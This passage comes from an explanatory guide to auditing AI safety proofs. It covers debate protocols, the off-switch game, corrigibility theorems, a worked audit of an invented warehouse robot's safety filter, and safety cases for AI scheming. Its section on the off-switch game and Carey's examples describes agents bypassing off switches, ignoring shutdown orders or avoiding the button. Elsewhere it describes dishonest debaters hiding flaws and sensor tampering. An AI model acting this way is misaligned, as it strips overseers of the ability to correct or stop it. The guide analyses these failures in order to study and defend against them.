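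There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. When α is above about 1 in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore strongest at the values of α where the guardrail was least useful. The experiment also could not test the main assumption, because the true list was always among the 1,024.

Data cannot always distinguish between the theories that matter. "Harm happened" and "the sensors recorded harm" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors. Caution has an advantage over averaging here, because a low α keeps both theories, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm could block the first attempt.

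### Scientist AI

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the theories' weights and predictions, and the network itself might be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk for Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. Most human writing appears in its training data as "this person claimed X" instead of "X". Its developers must never reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

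The main theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal answer. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's dangerous fraction. After training, the dangerous fraction of every group is at most C × R, and so is the overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a billion. If R is the same but C could be a trillion, the bound is 1 and the theorem is vacuous.

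The argument therefore depends on R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training has no direct reason to favor such a pattern. A critic might object that training could produce a hidden goal by accident, but they reply that C measures exactly this accidental enrichment. This makes the claim precise, but nobody can measure C or R by sampling if dangerous predictors are as rare as the argument requires.

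They also state that the guarantee is relative to the ideal answer given the data, and even that answer may miss a hazard. The guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. They specify what converting human writing must achieve, but have not yet given a complete algorithm for it.

### What the 2023 debate protocol proves

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which a human judge decides which of two systems is right. Their analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself. The simplest protocol works as follows.

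1. Debater A carries out the task and writes down every step, including how a person would answer each question of judgment.
2. Debater B points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task is. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People often disagree, so another version of debate uses probabilities. Suppose A reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, claiming that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with A's figure. The honest debater wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them raises the rate.

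This version requires that the result not be too sensitive to human judgment. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by at most K·ε. The number of human judgments grows with K². For a task that succeeds only if 1,000 people all say yes, K is about 1,000. Lowering each person's chance of saying yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of success to 37%.

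With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million human judgments even when K is 1, so a developer who cites the "constant" number of judgments should give the number. The team also checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants, so the logic is unlikely to be wrong.

The result depends on the assumption that someone could, with enough time, check the whole written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. They also note that the debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. In the theorem, the correct answer is whatever human judgment supports at each step, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

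### When neither side can find the flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so other protocols let A break a claim into subclaims and let B choose one to challenge. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know that A's argument has a flaw, but neither can find it, because that would require factoring the number. Beth Barnes described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they emerged in debate experiments.

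In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), B is an estimator that gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the flaw. A, the prover, then picks a subclaim and predicts whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the end the judge compares B's last estimate with human judgment. If one of ten ranges contains a factor, B can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90%. A cannot tell which range contains the factor, so it can gain little by challenging B's estimates.

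This protects against false claims, but a true claim could lose too if small doubts about its subclaims add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An honest A therefore needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ·ε of being wrong, however the errors coincide.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most papers support a drug, and 66 of 99 do | About 4 |
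| Most papers support a drug, and 50 of 99 do | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right | 100 |

If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for evidence that is naturally uncertain.

The theorems' numerical bounds are demanding. For an argument five levels deep with ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees that A answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if at most 1 question in about 400,000 has unstable arguments. The bound on B's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers.

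The proof constructs B's strategy using a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, just as a safe setting existed for the thermostat, but it doesn't show that training will find it. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the problem. Anyone relying on the result should check which version they have.

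*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets B challenge the stability of A's argument. If B shows that the argument is too sensitive, A loses. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the sensitivity calculation. If A says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and most do not, at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, so B has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those.

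Over five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 debates would catch it with 99% probability. Checking every subclaim would take 9.5 billion judgments. With 50 papers out of 99 at each level, the chance of catching the lie in one debate could be as low as 1 in 312 million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgment only by asking questions. Their guarantee applies to each question separately, while the 2025 theorem covers only the average.

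No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how stable real arguments are. Experiments with language models have found some evidence that debate helps judges reach correct answers, but they did not measure stability. A useful test would be to take real scientific or legal arguments, change the answers to a few subclaims and ask experts whether the conclusion still follows.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers a simpler alternative to debate. It extends single-AI proof protocols to tasks that consult human judgment, so a reviewer should ask what the second debater adds.

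### The off-switch game

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to allow this. The agent has the same goals as the human but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly would allow the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

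If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, deferring is worth

9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e.

The agent therefore defers only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Most of the loss comes from stopping good actions, so an overcautious overseer can weaken the agent's reason to defer. If the human never allows a bad action but stops 25% of good ones, deferring is worth only 6.75, and the agent bypasses the switch.

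The tolerated error also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Human error rate at which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

The general theorem is that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is certain of the action's value, it has no reason to defer to a human who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

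Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler traveling alone switch it off. But they warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little. They also acknowledge that the game has only one round and that the human is the agent's only source of information. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work found that private information can make even well-aligned agents resist shutdown.

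### When the agent's goal contains an error

The theorem assumes that the agent is already trying to serve the human and has accurate beliefs about what the human might want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls meeting the first assumption a difficult open problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that when the second fails, the agent can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

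In Carey's examples, programmers make a sign error in 10% of agents. Half the time, the error makes an action worth −50 to the human look very valuable to the agent. The agent then ignores an order to shut down because it attributes the order to human error. These cases make up 5% of the total and contribute −2.5 to the average result, while the most the human can ever gain is 2.

| Design | What a faulty agent does | Best average result for the human |
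|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Shutdown is hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Shutdown is hard-coded, but the agent can avoid the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| The agent earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an agent without the error | 0 |

Carey also tried compensating the agent for exactly what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button makes the agent any worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

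These examples do not contradict the theorem, because they violate its assumption of accurate beliefs. They are still a strong objection to relying on the theorem, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. The original paper left such mistakes to future work.

### "Provably corrigible" agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the agent value deference directly. The agent adds up five weighted scores: for waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh the safety scores.

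In the game above, the task is worth between −20 and 20. One set of weights that meets the conditions gives waiting a weight of 83 and the task a weight of 1. Waiting then scores 83 and acting without approval scores −83, while the task can make a difference of at most 40. The agent therefore waits even if the human is always wrong.

The theorem about a single round is correct, but much of its conclusion is built into the score. A program that always waits for approval would defer just as reliably. Deferring also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since it is worth −2 if the human is always wrong. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, and obtains a benefit only by assuming "vigilance", meaning that the human always stops an action that looks harmful on the available evidence. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, this one defers even if the human is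 not competent, but deferring is worthwhile only if the human is.

A real agent would have to learn the scores. The abstract gives a guarantee for scores learned to a certain average error ("mean-squared error"), but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error in the total score over every possible history. As with conformal prediction, a good average can hide a dangerous case, so ordinary test results cannot establish that limit.

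The theorem for several rounds covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent values a reward one round from now at γ times the same reward today. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all the safety weights. One margin is smaller than the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than a quarter of that total. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, which means γ must be below 1/9.

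Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights when γ is close to 1, but this also raises the total, so it cannot satisfy the condition. The guarantee of net benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It holds only if every safe round achieves the highest possible task value, and even then it permits no error, so it is vacuous in practice.

Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data and generalizing from it. Nayebi also acknowledges that current measures of honesty and side effects work for short chats, but that agents working for hours will need better ones. However, the whole result assumes accurate scores, and no proof guarantees them.

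### Which assumptions someone can check

These assumptions fall into the same groups as those of adaptive control.

| Assumption | Group | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers | Beforehand | Inspect the training code and the records of how developers chose the final version |
| The human overseer rarely errs | Beforehand, for familiar cases | Test the overseer on cases with known answers |
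| A person could check the whole argument | In use | Require the debater to write it out, and check samples |
| The argument is stable | In use, with the 2026 protocol | Let the opponent calculate its sensitivity |
| The true theory is among those considered, with enough prior weight | Uncheckable | Poor predictions can show that it is missing, but good ones cannot show that it is present |
| Training does not favor dangerous predictors | Uncheckable | No known test can count them |
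| The agent's goal, or its learned score, is accurate in every situation | Uncheckable | Tests cover only some situations |

The uncheckable assumptions resemble the assumption in the 1980 stability proofs that the relative degree is known exactly, because both concern whatever the designers left out. Debate researchers have made the most progress in replacing such an assumption, by now letting an opponent challenge an unstable argument during the debate.

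Carey recommends relying on one small, verified module for shutdown instead of a perfect goal. A reviewer can test whether the module cuts the power when someone presses the button, and then look for ways the agent could avoid the button. In Carey's examples, a working module gives an average gain of 0.9, while one that the agent can avoid gives a loss.

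## Writing the verdict, with a worked audit

A review helps other people only if it ends by stating which version of the claim survived scrutiny and what uses that version justifies. The audit below examines one claim from start to finish. The company, its robot and all the measurements are invented, but the safety method is real.

The company sells a warehouse robot that carries pallets at up to 2 meters per second. A neural network trained by trial and error drives it. The company calls the robot "provably collision-free" because a safety filter overrides the network whenever its commands would be dangerous.

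### How the safety filter works

The filter uses a control barrier function, which shows that a system never leaves a set of safe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the safety counterpart of a Lyapunov function.

1. **Define the safe states.** Let d be the gap to the obstacle ahead in meters and v the robot's speed. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the robot needs v²/8 meters to stop. The barrier function is h = d − v²/8, and a state counts as safe if h is at least 0.
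2. **Limit how fast h can fall.** The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −h. As h gets closer to zero it has to fall more slowly, so it never becomes negative.
3. **Find the commands that obey the limit.** If the robot brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v + v·b/4. The requirement is therefore b ≥ 4(1 − h/v). Full braking always meets it, so a safe command always exists.
4. **Change as little as possible.** If the network's command meets the requirement, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does.

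At 2 meters per second, the filter behaves as follows.

| Gap | h | Least braking the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | None |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 3.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |

Here h is the smallest gap the robot would reach if it braked fully from now on. Ames and colleagues give a general method for machines with limited actuators, which is to choose an emergency maneuver, such as hard braking, and let h be the worst value along it. To match what people mean by safety, the resulting set of states must also exclude every failure state, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out.

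### The six questions

The theorem covers a robot that drives straight toward a stationary obstacle, has exact measurements of the gap and its own speed, and can immediately brake at 4 m/s². Under those conditions, the robot never touches the obstacle, whatever the network commands. "Collision-free" is a broader claim than the theorem supports. A forklift can hit a robot that is standing still, and a person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 meters in the half second the robot needs to stop.

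Engineers can check the braking rate beforehand and log the reaction time during use, but nobody can check in advance that the detector, another neural network, will recognize everything people might leave in an aisle.

Suppose the auditors find that the company measured its braking deceleration of 4 m/s² on an empty robot, that a fully loaded one brakes at only 3 m/s², and that the brakes take up to 0.1 seconds to respond after an obstacle appears. Now suppose a box falls from a shelf and lands 0.6 meters ahead of a robot moving at 2 meters per second. The theorem certifies this state because h is 0.1.

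| Braking | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | None | 0.50 m | Stops 0.1 m short of the box |
| 3 m/s² | None | 0.67 m | Hits the box at 0.6 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.70 m | Hits the box at 0.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.87 m | Hits the box at 1.3 m/s |

With a gap of 0.6 meters, a braking rate just under 3.33 m/s² or a delay just over 50 milliseconds is enough to cause a collision. With a gap of 0.5 meters, which the theorem also certifies, any error, however small, causes one.

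The filter works much better when the robot detects an obstacle from far away. It starts to slow the robot at 2.5 meters and, in the model, never brakes harder than about 1.3 m/s² during the approach, so weak brakes alone would not cause a collision. A fair audit should mention this, since it limits the problem to obstacles the robot first detects at close range.

Learning contributes nothing to the guarantee, because the proof also works for a hand-written driving program or a network that always commands full speed. The company can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof. However, the filter can still stop the robot from doing its job, and the theorem holds even if the robot waits all night behind a badly parked pallet. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies undesired equilibria, where a system comes to rest away from its intended target.

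The deployed filter also differs from the one in the theorem. The proof treats time as continuous, but the camera supplies 20 frames per second, and the robot travels 0.1 meters between frames. The company could fix this by using a version of the theorem for filters that act at regular intervals, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does. The detector is a bigger gap, because the filter depends on it and the company has proved nothing about it.

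The company reports that the detector misses an obstacle in one frame out of 100,000. At 20 frames per second, that is one miss about every 83 minutes of running with something in view, and a fleet of 50 robots would have one every 100 seconds. The robot travels only 0.1 meters during a single missed frame. But the average doesn't show whether misses come in runs. The same rate could mean that the detector loses an obstacle for a full second about once every 28 hours, and the robot travels 2 meters in that time.

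### Rewriting the claim

The simplest repair is an extra rule: if the detector reports anything less than 1.1 meters ahead, the robot brakes fully until it stands still. That distance allows 0.67 meters for braking, 0.2 for the delay, 0.1 for one missed frame and 0.1 for errors in the measured gap. The company can then make a true claim:

> A fully loaded robot, driving in a straight line at up to 2 m/s, stops before it touches any stationary obstacle that comes into view at least 1 meter ahead. This assumes that the brakes slow it by at least 3 m/s², that they respond within 0.1 seconds (0.15 seconds if the detector misses a frame), that measured distances are accurate to within 0.1 meters, and that the detector never misses the obstacle in two consecutive frames.

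The proof takes one line. The robot travels at most 0.3 meters before the brakes respond and 0.67 meters afterward, for a total of 0.97 meters. After the repair, the robot can no longer drive right up to a shelf, so collecting pallets would need a slower mode with its own safety claim.

### Safety cases and defeaters

The rewritten claim still needs evidence for each of its assumptions, and a safety case is the usual place to record it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives an argument or evidence for each. For the robot, the smaller claims would concern the brakes, the delay, the measured gap and the detector, and the one-line proof would connect them to the main claim.

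The proof makes this connection unusually strong. According to *CoDefeater* (2024), the smaller claims in most safety cases support the larger one without making it certain. The remaining uncertainty about the robot comes from the measurements.

A safety case should also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by whether they attack the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim, and the audit produced defeaters of all three kinds.

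| Defeater | What it attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A loaded robot hits a box that lands 0.6 m ahead | The original claim | Sustained, so the company rewrites the claim and adds the braking rule |
| The brake tests used an empty robot | The evidence | Sustained, so the company repeats them with full loads |
| A low miss rate per frame does not rule out two misses in a row | The inference | Open |
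| Retraining could make the driving network reckless | The inference | Refuted, because the proof allows any command |
| The brakes could fail completely between weekly inspections | The claim | Accepted as a residual risk |

These outcomes follow *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024). If an investigation confirms a defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they can justify accepting the flaw as an insignificant risk. The case stays open until they have dealt with every defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping refuted defeaters on file, since later reviewers may have the same doubts.

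They illustrate the method with an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. One defeater is that any of these could soon fail. The electrician then has to add evidence about the bulb's life and state what "works" means.

A defeater has to be specific to be useful. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." It proposes a standard card that records, among other things, the reason for the doubt, the conditions in which it applies and the risk that remains after any fix. One example is a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument assumed that the sensors would make up for one another's mistakes, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. According to the card, this problem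 appeared in 15% of 100 test missions.

Gohar and colleagues also warn about "defeater hacking", in which developers list many trivial doubts and leave out the serious ones. A long list of resolved defeaters is therefore weak evidence of safety. A reviewer should look for the defeaters that would take the most work to fix.

### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of advanced AI models have begun to write similar arguments, mostly without theorems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims, graded with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". One limitation it lists is that the models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

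Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the final tests are only one part of the safety argument. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that someone stamps. OpenAI has since moved partway toward their position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

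A verdict can rate a narrow claim and a broad one separately, as an external review did for Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. The review took six people about four person-months in total.

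### Grades in plain words

For claims that do include a theorem, the following grades tell a reader what the proof covers and what it can justify.

| Grade | When it applies | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the deployed system within checked limits | The theorem covers the installed version, someone has checked every assumption, and the margin exceeds the measured errors | Use within those limits, with no second safeguard against the same hazard |
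| Proved for the deployed system while monitored conditions hold | Some assumptions can change during use, and a tested fallback takes over in time if they do | Use with the monitor and fallback running |
| Proved for one part, with tests for the rest | The property also depends on parts without a proof | Uses in which people can tolerate the failure rate that the tests support |
| Proved under an assumption that nobody can check | The theorem fits the system, but its most important assumption rests on judgment | Choosing between designs, or trials behind independent safeguards |
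| Proved of a model with no shown link to the system | Nobody has compared the model with the real machine | Further research, but not deployment |

A claim gets the grade of the weakest part that the property depends on. If measurements contradict a claim, the reviewer should call it false instead of giving it a low grade. The robot's original claim is false, and the rewritten one gets the third grade because only test results support the detector.

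The audit's verdict could read:

> The claim "provably collision-free" is false, because a loaded robot can hit an obstacle that appears 0.6 meters ahead. The rewritten claim rests on a proof for the braking rule and on tests for the brakes, sensors and detector. It supports using the robots only in aisles closed to people, and only if the owner accepts occasional damage to goods. The main open question is how often the detector misses an obstacle in two consecutive frames. This verdict no longer holds if the company changes the brakes, load limit, camera or detector, but retraining the driving network does not affect it.

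The same open defeater leads to different decisions in the two settings. In a closed aisle, the owner can accept missed obstacles as a residual risk, because the worst result is a crushed box. Where people are present, the company would have to resolve the defeater first.

The auditor also states in the verdict when it expires. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted AI developers to state when their safety cases expire, too. Developers are actively trying to give their models many of the abilities that they argue, in such a case, the models lack.

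### Errors that reviewers make

Reviewers can be unfair by demanding certainty. Any braking system might fail, so a reviewer who rejects the robot for that reason would have to reject every vehicle in the warehouse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) counts a case as complete once its authors have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The reviewer should ask how large the accepted risks are and compare them with those of the alternative, which here might be forklifts with human drivers.

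Another error is to attack a theorem for failing outside its stated scope. In the L1 dispute, each side accused the other of misreading what the results covered. The rewritten claim does not cover moving forklifts, which is a reason to keep them out of the aisle but not a flaw in the proof. The gap is a serious objection if the company still advertises the robot as collision-free.

Reviewers can also stray outside their own definitions. Google DeepMind's case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The external reviewers offered two counterexamples: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and the software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. But they had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss does not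 meet that definition. The CrowdStrike update does, since it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and it is enough to refute the general assumption. However, both events were accidents, so they do not show how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose without getting caught.

Finally, a reviewer who has found several gaps may dismiss a partial guarantee that is still better than testing. The proof for the robot's braking rule covers every command that any driving network could send. If the company relied on tests alone, 3,000 staged approaches without a collision would support only the claim that the collision rate is below about one in 1,000, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it retrained the network. With the proof, the company can use those 3,000 runs to find out how often the detector misses an obstacle twice in a row.
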